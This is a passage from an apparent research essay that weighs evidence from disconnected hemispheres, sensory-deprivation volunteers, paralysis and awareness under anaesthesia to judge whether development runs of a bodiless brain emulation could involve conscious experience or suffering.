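One likely reason the networks persist is that they partly reflect wiring. The operation on the two boys left the main fibre bundles within the hemisphere intact, and Blauwblomme and colleagues suggest as a working hypothesis that anatomy drives the activity. Timescale probably matters too. Bauer and colleagues analysed fluctuations lasting about 12 to 110 seconds, while a slow wave lasts about one second. Activity in two regions could rise and fall together over a minute even if the neurons in both fell silent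 every second or so.

Some of the signal is not neural, because the hemispheres still share a blood supply. In the younger boy, an apparent link between the disconnected cortex and the cerebellum disappeared when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein.

The scans and the EEGs are therefore compatible, although they come from different patients. The EEGs deserve more weight on the question of experience, because slow waves distinguish waking from deep sleep better than resting networks do. So a developer who found a default-mode network in a free run of an emulation would have good evidence of having copied the wiring, but very little evidence about whether the emulation was having experiences.

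### Experience during slow waves

During a slow wave, cortical neurons fire together for a while and then fall silent together. These silences, called Off-periods, interrupt the long chains of activity that pass between regions in a waking brain. Many researchers think consciousness needs such chains, so it is plausible that slow waves help cause unconsciousness.

Slow oscillations in the EEG do not always indicate unconsciousness. Colombo and colleagues cite three studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. The sleepers reported no experience in 22 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the study, and otherwise reported dreams or a vague sense of having dreamed. In N3, the deepest stage, a large survey found reports of no experience in about 70 per cent of cases. Some of these sleepers may have had experiences and forgotten them. People with Angelman syndrome,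 a rare genetic condition, can be conscious while large slow oscillations dominate their EEG.

The type of slow wave may matter to whether there is any experience. Large, steep waves seem to reflect arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, and sleepers who show them are more likely to report a dream. Small, shallow waves arise locally within the cortex and predict reports of no experience. The children's waves resemble the small type, and their disconnected cortex no longer receives the arousing signals. However, the team had only 19 scalp electrodes and would want a denser array to confirm the resemblance. Scalp recordings can also miss small areas of more wakeful activity.

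Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. That seems right, but it would be a weak basis for a general permission to run emulations, because even a 30 per cent chance of experience, as in the survey of N3 sleep, would add up over a large sweep of runs.

### How disconnection produces slow waves

Researchers have known for decades that isolated cortex tends towards slow waves. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments on slabs of cortex that had lost their connections to the rest of the brain. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres produced bursts of activity only about once every 10 to 30 seconds. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of one fold of human cortex, oscillated regularly at roughly 1 Hz. The larger slabs contain more neurons to excite one another. Cortex seems to return to slow waves when nothing prevents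 it.

Arousal signals from the brainstem and thalamus normally prevent it by keeping cortical neurons excitable, partly through the release of chemicals called neuromodulators. Without these signals, neurons sit further from their firing threshold. *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response*, a study of patients with severe brain injuries, gives typical voltages of about −70 millivolts in isolated slabs and −65 to −55 millivolts in awake, connected cortex.

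The other ingredient is adaptation, a kind of fatigue. When a neuron fires, potassium currents build up and make it harder for the neuron to fire again. Lower levels of neuromodulators strengthen these currents. When the currents are stronger, a burst of activity exhausts the network, which falls silent, recovers and fires again.

Cattani, Galluzzi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity*, reproduced this with a network of 8,880 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the same simplified type that Shiu and colleagues used for the fly. The voltage V of an excitatory neuron follows

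dV/dt = −V/τ + I − g_a · a

da/dt = −a/τ_a, with a rising by 1 each time the neuron fires

Here τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away, I is the input from other neurons, and a is the neuron's fatigue, which fades with a time constant τ_a of 150 milliseconds. The strength of adaptation, g_a, sets how much fatigue holds the neuron back. The input includes background drive, which in the runs below gave each excitatory neuron random spikes from about 3,300 outside sources, or about 820 spikes a second in total. The researchers kept this drive constant and changed only g_a.

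| Adaptation strength (mV/s) | Activity of the network | State it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | steady firing without Off-periods | wakefulness |
| 40 | an Off-period about every 16 seconds | lighter non-REM sleep |
| 45 | frequent Off-periods | deep sleep |
| 57.5 | regular alternation of firing and silence | anaesthesia |
| 90 | long silences | burst suppression, seen in very deep anaesthesia |

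Reducing the background drive shifted the network in the same direction, although the strength of adaptation had more effect. In another simulation, the researchers joined two such networks and stimulated one of them. Activity passed back and forth between the two when adaptation was weak, but soon ended in an Off-period when it was strong.

A much more detailed simulation also suggests that isolation alone is not enough to produce slow waves. In *Sleep waves in a large‐scale corticothalamic model*, a cortical column with no thalamus attached produced irregular, low-amplitude activity when the modellers set the potassium leak through the cell membranes to a low value. Whether isolated model cortex produces slow waves can therefore depend on a parameter value the modellers choose.

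### Would a disconnected emulation do the same?

Nobody yet has a faithful mammalian emulation to disconnect, so any answer is an inference. There are several reasons to think a disconnected emulation might not fall into a sleep-like state on its own.

The model may have no adaptation. The equations of the 2024 fly model are close to those of Cattani and colleagues without the fatigue term. A mammalian model of that kind, with enough excitation to keep it active, would lack the mechanism that produces the Off-periods in the table. However, a model without potassium currents could still produce Off-periods if it included synaptic fatigue or slow inhibition, which Cattani and colleagues note can have a similar effect. Models with realistic ion channels are more likely to include a mechanism for Off-periods.

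A model can also have wakefulness built into its constants. If developers fit each neuron's excitability to recordings from awake animals and do not simulate neuromodulators separately, the fitted values already include the neuromodulators' effect on arousal. Cutting the model off from its brainstem, or never building one, would not change those values. Living cortex loses its arousal signals when a surgeon cuts the fibres, but this model would keep behaving as if they were still arriving.

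Bayne and colleagues speculate that replacing the input an isolated hemisphere has lost, for example by stimulating its neurons directly, might restore the neurons' excitability and perhaps some form of consciousness in patients. Modellers of isolated cortex already do much the same when they add background drive to their models. *Sleep-like cortical dynamics during wakefulness and their network effects following brain injury* (Massimini, Corbetta and colleagues, 2024) proposes that doctors might help patients recover by modulating slow waves to reawaken parts of the brain. If an isolated hemisphere is probably unconscious because of its slow waves, a treatment that abolishes them would remove the main reason for thinking it unconscious.

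Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possibilities, and how much this matters depends on which is true. Signals from below the cortex might only cause consciousness, as lightning causes a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. In that case random drive might be enough. Alternatively, activity in the deeper structures might itself be part of the physical basis of consciousness. A patch of simulated cortex would then be unconscious however healthy its firing looked. Nobody knows which view is correct, and the answer may differ from one deep structure to another.

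On either view, hemispherotomy is a poor guide to an emulation of an entire brain. The disconnected hemisphere has lost its brainstem and thalamus as well as its senses. A whole-brain emulation with no body would lack only the senses and the body, and its simulated brainstem could still send arousal signals to its cortex, so it would be more like a whole brain kept alive outside the skull. The children's recordings are therefore most relevant to tests of isolated cortex and much less relevant to the later, more worrying runs.

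The children's second recordings also took place at least seven months after surgery, whereas a development run may cover only the first few seconds of isolation. Animal experiments suggest that cortical activity is less settled soon after isolation. According to *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*, silencing the thalamus of anaesthetised cats slowed the cortex's oscillation for at least 12 hours, and it returned to its earlier frequency within 30 hours. *Age dependency of trauma-induced neocortical epileptogenesis* describes experiments in which researchers cut the fibres beneath a region of cat cortex. Activity above the cut dropped sharply at first. Three or four hours later, slow waves had at least partly recovered in 30 per cent of the cats. In the other 70 per cent, the slow waves periodically turned into seizure-like discharges.

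Living tissue also changes in response to its recent activity. Saberi-Moghadam, Simi and colleagues treated cultured cortical neurons with a mixture of the neuromodulators present during waking (*In vitro Cortical Network Firing is Homeostatically Regulated*, 2018). Afterwards the neurons fired in longer bursts with shorter gaps, and the effect grew with the dose, much as people sleep more deeply after a long day. A model with fixed parameters would lack this response, so without input it could stay indefinitely in a state that living cortex would leave.

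A developer could at least check the spike record for Off-periods, but a short recording might mislead. At an adaptation strength of 40, the network of Cattani and colleagues fell silent on its own only about every 16 seconds, so ten seconds of undisturbed activity could easily have looked like wakefulness. Yet 76 per cent of brief artificial pulses triggered an Off-period.

The spectral exponent would be harder to use. It describes scalp recordings, so developers would have to calculate the EEG their model would produce, and they could not assume that human thresholds still applied. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020), in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, raise the same problem with thresholds for measures of brain complexity. A body temperature of 40°C means illness in a person but is normal in a bird, and we can tell the difference by checking temperature against other signs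 of health. For consciousness, the other signs are reports and behaviour, which a true island cannot provide.

Bayne and his co-authors replied to Cecconi and colleagues that anyone who attributes consciousness to animals faces a version of the same problem. They added that disconnected hemispheres and organoids, unlike silicon-based systems, consist of neurons, so doubts about whether the material matters can be set aside. An emulation runs on silicon, so this part of their reply does not remove those doubts in its case.

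Slow waves in an isolated cortical model would still be mildly reassuring, because isolated living cortex also produces them and is probably unconscious or nearly so. If the model fires steadily instead, it is not behaving like isolated cortex, and its developers can take no reassurance from the children's recordings.

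## Volunteers and patients deprived of sensation or movement

Healthy volunteers, unlike isolated cortex, can report what their state is like. Since 1951, researchers have shut volunteers away from light, sound and touch for periods ranging from a few minutes to two weeks. Some noticed odd effects within minutes. Those who hallucinated typically began within a day or two. About a third of the people in long North American experiments left early. The volunteers were certainly conscious, so their reports help show whether the state is bad for the subject and how long it must last to matter, which are two of the conditions for deprivation.

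### The first hour

*Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* describes an experiment in which 57 per cent of sighted participants saw flashes or patterns in response to sounds after five minutes without sight. Visual deprivation also makes the visual cortex easier to excite. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head makes people see a flash if it is strong enough. According to *Short-term visual deprivation reduces interference effects of task-irrelevant facial expressions*, a weaker pulse than usual was enough after 45 minutes without light, and the effect lasted for two hours after the light returned.

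These changes are not unpleasant in themselves. They look like adjustments that circuits make when their input falls, and developers decide whether an emulation can make them. An emulation with fixed parameters could not raise its own excitability, so it might never have hallucinations that depend on such a rise, though a more faithful emulation might.

In *The Psychotomimetic Effects of Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, Mason and Brady (2009) left 19 people alone for 15 minutes in a dark chamber that absorbs almost all sound. Some had scored high on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations, and others low. Both groups reported more psychotic-like experiences than usual, such as perceptual distortions.

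Being alone in a strange room might cause some of these effects, so *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) included a secluded office as a comparison. The 18 hallucination-prone and 18 less prone participants reported slightly more distortions and slightly less capacity for pleasure in the office than at baseline. Both effects were larger in darkness and silence, so the lack of light and sound does seem to contribute.

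Participants may also report odd experiences because they think the experimenters expect them. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel and Mason, 2015) tested this with 46 people. Proneness to hallucination best predicted how much someone's experiences changed, and anxiety at the time also helped predict it. Suggestibility did not, which counts against the idea that participants were just obliging the experimenters. If these differences between people carry over to emulations, a test run that one person's emulation tolerates could disturb another's.

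Boredom may start just as early. In a 2014 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. All 42 participants they analysed had earlier said they would pay to avoid the shock, yet 18 pressed the button. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people find being alone with their thoughts unpleasant.

Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, drew a milder conclusion from the same data. Most participants never shocked themselves and only 17 per cent did so more than twice, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time just thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy just thinking and were surprised when they didn't.

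A later set of experiments, *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, found that even more participants, 63 to 89 per cent, pressed the button to shock themselves. Prompting people to think unpleasant thoughts did not significantly change how many shocks they took, so escaping bad thoughts is probably not the main motive. People left with nothing to do evidently want something to happen, but that is weak evidence that thinking for a quarter of an hour is painful.

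### The first days

The long experiments began at McGill University in Montreal, where Donald Hebb's group wanted to understand brainwashing and the lapses of attention in people who watch radar screens. In 1954, Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results, from 22 male students. In *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (1955), Doane extended the work with 13 more and described the procedure in detail.

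Each student lay on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle with a lamp always on. A translucent mask let in light but no shapes, and fans hummed constantly. Cotton gloves and long cardboard cuffs limited touch. Three times a day, the students took off the gloves and cuffs and sat on the edge of the bed to eat, and they could smoke a cigarette after each meal. They could talk to the experimenters through a microphone. They earned $20 a day and could leave whenever they liked.

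Nine of Doane's 13 students had visual hallucinations. Lights or lines usually came first, then patterns like wallpaper, and in some cases objects or whole scenes. The first images appeared after 30.6 hours on average. Doane also checked the records of 29 earlier McGill subjects. In the 18 cases where he could tell when the hallucinations began, the average was 33.0 hours. Four others were confident they had seen nothing, and seven were unsure when their images had appeared or whether they had been awake.

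The time before the first images varied very widely around these averages. In Doane's own group it ranged from half an hour to 55 hours. In the earlier group it ranged from 9 to 85 hours, and half of the 18 had begun seeing images by the twentieth hour.

These hours also include sleep. Potter (1970), in *The Effects of Perceptual Deprivation on Sleep in Human Subjects*, studied eight people during four or seven days of deprivation and found that they slept far more than usual at first, but nearly normal amounts by about the fourth day. An emulation may be unable to sleep. If so, its first day without input would contain many more waking hours than a student's.

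Losing sight alone can have a similar effect. In *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 volunteers for 96 hours spread over five days. The blindfold shut out all light, but the volunteers could walk about, listen to music and have visitors. Ten hallucinated, usually starting between the first and second day, although a few started within hours. None of the 18 people in the comparison groups, who wore no blindfold, hallucinated.

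Most of these images were pleasant or amusing. One woman saw sunsets so bright she could hardly look at them, and wished she could paint. Another, standing in front of what she knew was a mirror, saw a green face with big eyes and was very frightened. Merabet and colleagues count only two cases in which the images were frightening or made it harder to move around. A hallucination is therefore a sign that the brain is reacting to missing input, but it is a poor measure of suffering.

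Later laboratories could not reproduce everything that the McGill group had found. The McGill students saw walls bulge and people shrink or swell when they took off their masks. Zubek (1972), in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, reviewed the evidence, much of it from his own laboratory at the University of Manitoba. Researchers in several countries had looked for these distortions and not found them, even after 14 days of isolation. Zubek suspected that some peculiar combination of procedure, personality and motivation at McGill had caused them, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

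Laboratories also disagreed about how common hallucinations were, largely because they defined hallucinations differently. Zubek cites a study by Weinstein and colleagues of 71 people who spent three days in isolation. If any report of lights, patterns or objects counted, 74 per cent had hallucinated. The figure fell to 23 per cent if the images also had to be outside the person's control, and to 2 per cent if they had to seem real, at least at first. The strictest definition is too narrow for judging whether a run could harm someone, because the green face was frightening even though the blindfolded volunteers knew that what they saw was unreal.

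Isolation also affected thinking, though unevenly. After a week with unpatterned light and steady noise, volunteers did worse at arithmetic, verbal fluency and abstract reasoning, but their memory for strings of digits was unaffected. In darkness and silence, people became better at recalling meaningful material for about the first 24 hours and then worse. After 14 days of isolation, some volunteers could not settle to study for up to eight days. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Human Resources Research Office, 1966) reports that the US Army's four-day experiments in a dark, quiet cubicle also affected many aspects of behaviour.

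A recent review, *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, says that a few days or weeks of reduced stimulation can bring on depressive symptoms and loss of motivation. It mentions prisoners, hospital patients and polar researchers. These people have other reasons to be unhappy, including illness, loneliness and being unable to leave, so their cases are weak evidence about the effects of missing sensation alone.

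### Darkness, diffuse light and confinement

An experimenter can deprive someone of information by removing as much light and sound as possible, or by keeping light and sound at ordinary levels but removing all pattern, as the McGill group did with translucent masks and humming fans. The difference matters for emulations because background drive works more like the second method.

Zubek and his colleagues compared several week-long conditions. One of their measures was the alpha rhythm, an electrical rhythm of about 10 Hz at the back of the head that is strongest in relaxed wakefulness and slows during isolation.

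| Condition, for one week | Average slowing of the alpha rhythm | Effect on thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatterned light and steady noise | 1.21 Hz | worse on most of the tests |
| Darkness and silence | 0.85 Hz | worse only at remembering and recognising nonsense syllables |
| Unpatterned light and noise, with physical exercise | 0.60 Hz | almost none |
| Confinement to a room with television, books and visitors | about half the slowing with unpatterned input | little or none |

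On these measures, uninformative input was worse than very little input. If that carried over to emulations, the noise that keeps a cortical model's firing rates normal might be worse for a subject than no input. The analogy is loose, because diffuse light reaches a volunteer through the eyes and the ordinary visual pathway, while modellers usually deliver random spikes straight to neurons throughout a circuit. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that adding noise makes a run without input easier on the subject.

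The evidence is less consistent for hallucinations. Doane put five students who were already hallucinating into complete darkness. Their images became more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours the images had disappeared in three students and faded greatly in the other two. This suggests that the hallucinations needed light. Yet most participants in the blindfold experiment hallucinated in total darkness. They were free to move and listen, and Merabet and colleagues noticed that the images often fitted what the person was doing. One woman who reached for a water jug felt that she saw it as she poured. Input from the other senses may have shaped or triggered these images, and an emulation with no body would lack that input.

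Physical confinement had substantial effects of its own. In the Manitoba experiment, people confined to a pleasant room with a television reported restlessness, worries, inefficient thinking and experiences resembling hallucinations, and sensory restriction made these more frequent. Harper (1973), in *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, reviews two decades of such research and concludes that confinement and sensory restriction could each produce many of the classic effects, while social isolation was relatively unimportant. Volunteers may therefore have disliked the experience partly because they knew they were shut in. An emulation of an adult might also know that it was confined, but a model of a patch of cortex presumably could not.

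Immobility is a third factor. *Effects of Immobilization*, the 1966 paper by Zubek and MacNeill that the 2008 roadmap cites, is about people who were kept still. In a later Manitoba experiment that Zubek describes, volunteers spent a week with unpatterned input and were completely immobilised during the day. Their depth perception deteriorated, and so did their ability to judge an object's size at different distances. Immobility alone did not have this effect, nor did unpatterned input alone in earlier experiments.

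The benefits of exercise fit this result. A few exercises in the isolation chamber prevented nearly all the deficits in thinking and coordination, although the volunteers still could not see patterns or hear anything interesting. Movement gives the brain input that changes with its own commands. This is some reason to give an emulation even a crude body before improving its simulated surroundings, provided that the body's signals make sense.

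### Choice and escape

Many people pay to float in a dark, quiet tank of warm salt water. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018) gave 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders a one-hour float and found that their anxiety fell. These people had chosen to be there and could get out. A newly started emulation cannot get out and has no choice about being there, even if the person whose brain it copies agreed to the procedure beforehand.

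In the longer isolation experiments, about a third of North American volunteers left early. Zubek notes that this was true whether they had agreed to stay for 2, 4, 7 or 14 days. If isolation became unbearable after some fixed number of hours, a larger share of volunteers should have left the longest experiments. The steady proportion suggests that tolerance depends heavily on the individual and on what they expect. In Japanese experiments lasting one or two days, hardly anyone left.

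Volunteers who quit isolation experiments tell us the most about how an emulation that cannot leave might respond. In one Manitoba experiment, 18 volunteers completed a week of isolation and 13 did not. Those who stayed excreted no more adrenaline than people living normally. Those who quit after the second day showed no rise in adrenaline during the first two days, but a striking rise by the time they quit. Averaging the results of all the volunteers would have hidden this rise, as would ending the test after 48 hours. McGill turned away applicants who doubted that they could stand the conditions, so its results probably understate how badly an unselected person would do.

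How much people seek stimulation is better evidence of how they feel than their hallucinations are. Isolated students at McGill could ask for recordings of stock-market reports, advertisements and sermons for children, and they asked for more in the second half of their isolation than in the first. The US Navy later repeated this with recruits, who spent more and more time listening to stock-market reports as the days went by, while recruits living normally spent less. The isolated recruits' increasing use of such dull recordings suggests that having no input was unpleasant and became more so over several days.

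A developer could copy this test if an emulation had even one output. The developer would only need to let a chosen group of motor neurons switch on some patterned input, then see whether the emulation learned to use it. A negative result would prove little, because the emulation might not have discovered the connection.

### Paralysis and loss of touch

The volunteers in the cubicles could all move if they wanted to. In 1947, however, the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him completely with the active ingredient of curare, a South American arrow poison. They wanted to find out whether the drug also dulls the mind, as some doctors believed. They gave him about two and a half times the dose that stops breathing and ventilated him artificially. Smith remained conscious throughout and afterwards accurately described what had happened around him, which shows that a person can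 be fully awake while unable to make any voluntary movement.

Smith knew what was happening and trusted the people who kept him breathing, but such knowledge does not always prevent distress. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a post on an anaesthesia blog, describes later experiments with modern paralysing drugs. One drug caused a feeling of profound heaviness, while another felt like lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was still common, and one volunteer believed they were about to die. The researchers concluded that even a fully informed anaesthesiologist could panic within seconds. In a more recent study, six healthy volunteers withdrew because of panic or discomfort, although the researchers were aiming only for partial paralysis. Patients who accidentally wake up paralysed during surgery have had no warning that this would happen.

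This reaction came on faster than any other in these experiments, and missing sensation did not cause it. Curare-like drugs block the signal from nerve to muscle, so a paralysed person can still hear, feel pain and notice that they can no longer control their breathing. An emulation of a human brain might be in an even stranger position, since it would send commands to muscles and receive no sign that anything had happened. An emulation that remembers having a body could find this terrifying, but a mouse emulation may not have thoughts of dying that would make the experience worse.

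People can adapt to permanent paralysis. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, most of whom can communicate only by moving their eyes. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their quality of life, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had been locked in longer tended to be happier.

This result is a reason to hesitate before assuming that a severely restricted life is miserable. But the survey could include only people who had survived, joined an association and had some way to answer, and nearly half of the people contacted did not reply. Most people with the syndrome can also see and hear, and they have had months or years to adjust. The survey did not cover the first hour with the syndrome, which most resembles a development run.

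The physician Jonathan Cole's *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991) describes Ian Waterman, an Englishman who had almost the opposite loss. At 19 he lost all sense of touch and body position below the neck after an illness. His muscles still worked, but at first he could not control them because he could not feel where his limbs were. Over many months he learned to sit, stand and walk by watching his body and planning each movement. He could fall if the lights went out. He kept his sight, hearing and sense of balance, and could still feel pain and temperature.

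Waterman recovered because vision could partly replace the missing sense. This suggests that one good sensory channel may help more than several poor ones, if the subject can use it to see the results of its actions and has time to learn. If a developer attached a camera to an emulation but froze its synapses, the emulation could not adapt to the camera's input.

### Phantom sights

People who lose their sight after years of seeing often continue to have visual experiences. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with damaged vision see detailed figures, animals or buildings although their minds are otherwise clear. *The Charles Bonnet syndrome* (1991) analyses 64 published cases, in which episodes lasted from a few seconds to most of a day and recurred for days to years. Nine patients with injured optic nerves saw flashes or kaleidoscopic patterns in response to sounds, in some cases within one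 to three days of the damage.

These experiences seem to come from spontaneous brain activity. Weizmann Institute's *A Brain Mechanism underlying “Vision” in the Blind is Revealed* describes brain scans of five people who had lost their sight and reported their hallucinations as they happened. Sighted people watched films that imitated those hallucinations. Activity in the visual cortex built up slowly before each hallucination in the blind participants, but rose sharply in response to the film in the sighted ones.

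Visual cortex that gets nothing from the eyes can still produce vivid images from its own activity, at least when the rest of the brain is awake and remembers what seeing was like. This is the most direct link between the human evidence and a free run. An emulation of an adult brain would have the same visual memories in its synapses. If it is conscious, it could experience a run with no visual input as full of images, and the blindfolded volunteers' experience suggests that many of these would be harmless.

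### What every subject still had

Zubek points out that researchers cannot remove all sensation from a living person. The most severe method was to float volunteers, naked except for an opaque mask, in slowly moving water at 34.5°C and tell them to keep still. No one endured this for longer than about eight hours. The volunteers could still feel the water and the mask and hear their own breathing and heartbeat, and their balance organs still responded to gravity. In the cubicles, people also had meals, conversation and trips to the toilet to break up the day.

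A brain model with no body might have no sensation or movement at all. No volunteer or patient has reported on such a state, so developers cannot assume that the model would be safe for the average of about 30 hours before hallucinations began, or even for the half hour before the first student hallucinated.

The deprivation also begins differently. Volunteers entered the cubicle knowing where they were, why they were there and roughly when it would end. Knowing how much time had passed also helped people tolerate immersion in water. An emulation could begin its first run already cut off, with a person's last memories from before the scan and no explanation, which would be closer to waking up paralysed than to lying in a cubicle.

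An emulation might also be better off than the volunteers. It would not get stiff or need the toilet, and panic may depend partly on a racing heart and a surge of adrenaline, which a model without a body would not have. Much of its experience would depend on how developers set the simulated blood chemistry. Circuits in the brainstem respond to carbon dioxide in the blood, and a rise makes people feel that they are suffocating. If developers set this value too high, a conscious emulation could feel constantly short of air. At a normal value, it might not feel this way, even though it was not breathing.

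The human time course therefore does not give a lower limit for harm or predict when harm would begin. Many development runs would cover only seconds or minutes of model time, which is shorter than almost all of these experiments. We learn very little from the volunteers about the first few seconds, except that an awake and well-informed person who suddenly cannot move may already be panicking.

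## Anaesthesia as evidence and as a model for safer runs

Most people who have surgery under general anaesthesia seem to experience nothing. If developers could put a brain model into a similar state, they could run it without harming it, even if it were capable of consciousness. But doctors sometimes mistake a conscious patient for an unconscious one, because someone who lies still and later remembers nothing may have been awake during the surgery. Developers could make this mistake even more easily, since a model's outputs and memory are among the easiest parts to remove.

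### Unconsciousness, dreams, paralysis and amnesia

An unconscious person has no experiences, while a person in disconnected consciousness has experiences but is unaware of their surroundings. Dreamers are in this state, and so are many people under the anaesthetic ketamine, who may not respond to anything but later describe vivid dreams. A paralysed person can be fully aware but unable to show it, as Scott Smith was on curare. Someone with amnesia has experiences but no lasting memory of them. In an operating theatre, a paralysed patient who will remember nothing looks just like an unconscious one.

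Developers would create the equivalents of paralysis and amnesia in routine work. A model with no motor outputs is paralysed, and discarding a run and returning to an earlier checkpoint erases the run from the model's memory more completely than any drug could. Neither makes it less likely that the model had experiences during the run. Removing its sensory input may not make experiences less likely either, since a conscious model might then dream.

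A dreaming model would not necessarily suffer. Pandit, Wang and Andrade, in *NAP5 Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, cite studies in which 6 to 50 per cent of patients recalled dreams from around the time of their operation. The dreams were mostly pleasant, although patients may have had them while waking up rather than during surgery. These findings are mildly encouraging, but a developer could not count on a bodiless model having pleasant dreams.

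### Patients who respond and then forget

Many surgical patients receive drugs to make them unconscious and another drug to paralyse their muscles. In the 1970s, an anaesthetist named Tunstall devised the isolated forearm technique, which lets these patients signal that they are awake. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one forearm before injecting the paralysing drug, so that the drug cannot reach that hand, and can then ask the patient to squeeze.

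For *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues used the isolated forearm technique in several hospitals just after doctors had inserted a breathing tube. About 5 per cent of patients responded, which the researchers considered a conservative figure, according to the review *General Anesthesia*. A later study, summarised in the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), tested 338 people aged 18 to 40. Eleven per cent responded to commands, and about half of those indicated that they were in pain. None remembered the commands afterwards. Responses were less common among patients who had received anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in.

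As a control, the later study also tested patients with nonsense speech. Thirteen responded to a command but not to nonsense, and four did the opposite, so some of the squeezes were probably not answers. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) gives further reasons for caution. Patients in forearm studies seldom move unless someone asks them to, although a frightened person would presumably try to raise the alarm. In two trials with 300 lightly anaesthetised patients who had received no paralysing drug, none responded to commands. Still, it is hard to see how a patient could answer a question about pain without understanding it, and it seems safer to assume that such patients feel something.

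Far fewer patients remember being awake than respond in the forearm studies. A national audit in the UK and Ireland collected reports of accidental awareness and compared them with the number of operations. Its summary, *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014), estimates one case in 19,600 anaesthetics. The response rates in the forearm studies are 1,000 to 2,000 times higher, but this comparison exaggerates the gap, because the audit depended on patients coming forward, while the forearm studies tested people when awareness is especially likely. Still, even when researchers question every patient after surgery, they typically find only one or two cases per thousand.

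Forgetting probably explains much of the difference. Pandit and colleagues describe experiments in which sedated volunteers could hold a conversation but not recall it later. If an emulation reports nothing unpleasant about its earlier runs, that is therefore weak evidence that they were harmless, especially if its developers restored it from a checkpoint saved before those runs.

### Paralysis and distress

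The audit found one case of awareness in every 8,200 anaesthetics that included a paralysing drug and one in every 135,900 that did not. One reason is that an unparalysed patient who starts to wake will often move, and the anaesthetist can then give more anaesthetic. The paralysing drug removes this warning, and so does running a brain emulation without a body.

Auditors examined 141 reports of awareness under anaesthesia that they judged at least possible. About half of the patients had felt no distress, and some were merely interested in what the surgeons were saying. Of the distressed patients, 67 per cent were upset mainly by being paralysed, and only 11 per cent by pain alone. Two thought they had died. Another patient, who reported neither pain nor paralysis, was severely distressed at "being alive only in the head" and later developed post-traumatic stress disorder. This is probably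 the audit's closest report to what a bodiless run might be like, although the patient could still hear and feel some touch.

People coped better when they understood what was happening. In one case, staff accidentally gave a patient the paralysing drug before the anaesthetic. The patient thought they were dying of a stroke, but the anaesthetist immediately explained that he or she knew what was wrong and could fix it. The patient had flashbacks for a few days but little lasting trouble. Pandit and colleagues think talking to a patient who may be awake is probably more important than trying to erase the memory with drugs, but a developer could not reassure an emulation that has no hearing.

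Pandit also offers a theory of why paralysis is so distressing. When lower parts of the brain start a movement, they send the cortex a copy of the command, called an efference copy. The cortex compares this copy with the sensations that the movement produces. If they match, the cortex does little. If the body does not move, the mismatch arouses the cortex, which sends stronger commands that also fail. An epidural anaesthetic blocks signals in both directions, so the cortex has no feedback to compare, and patients are usually calm and slightly sedated.

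If this is right, an open-loop run with recorded sensory input could be worse than a run with no input. The model would be like a paralysed person, receiving rich sensations that never changed in response to its commands. A model with neither input nor output would be more like someone with an epidural. However, Pandit admits that the theory came after the observations and does not yet make a testable prediction. Patients in forearm studies may also be calmer simply because doctors prepared them. The theory is too weak to show that withholding input is kind, but it is a reason not to assume that recordings would comfort a paralysed model.

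The "Liverpool technique" in anaesthesia relied mainly on deep paralysis and used less of the drugs that cause unconsciousness, partly because anaesthetists wrongly thought that fewer signals from the muscles would make the brain less aroused. Pandit describes the technique as discredited.

### The pig brains at Yale

One research team has already had to plan for the possibility of experience in a brain with no body. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) used brains from pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected each brain to a pump that circulated a blood substitute at body temperature for six hours. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* likens the apparatus to a heart-lung support machine combined with a dialysis machine. The team used about 300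 brains, most of them to develop the method, and reported data from 32 that received the final treatment.

The treated brains consumed oxygen and glucose, and their cells stayed largely intact. Surface electrodes never recorded organised electrical activity. But the fluid contained drugs that block neural activity, so it is unclear whether the drugs were suppressing organised activity or the brains had lost the capacity for it. When the researchers cut thin slices from the hippocampus and washed the drugs out, individual neurons fired in response to injected current and received spontaneous signals from other neurons.

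The team monitored each brain throughout and kept anaesthetics at hand. They would have cooled or anaesthetised the brain if global activity had returned. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that everyone had agreed in advance not to continue experiments on revived global activity without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight.

Developers could copy much of this. They could block activity in the whole model by default, test its parts separately, and have software stop any run in which organised activity appears unexpectedly. The precedent helps less once they want the whole network to be active. Vrselja and colleagues could answer most of their questions about cells and blood vessels without reviving the brain's electrical activity, but an emulation has to become active to succeed.

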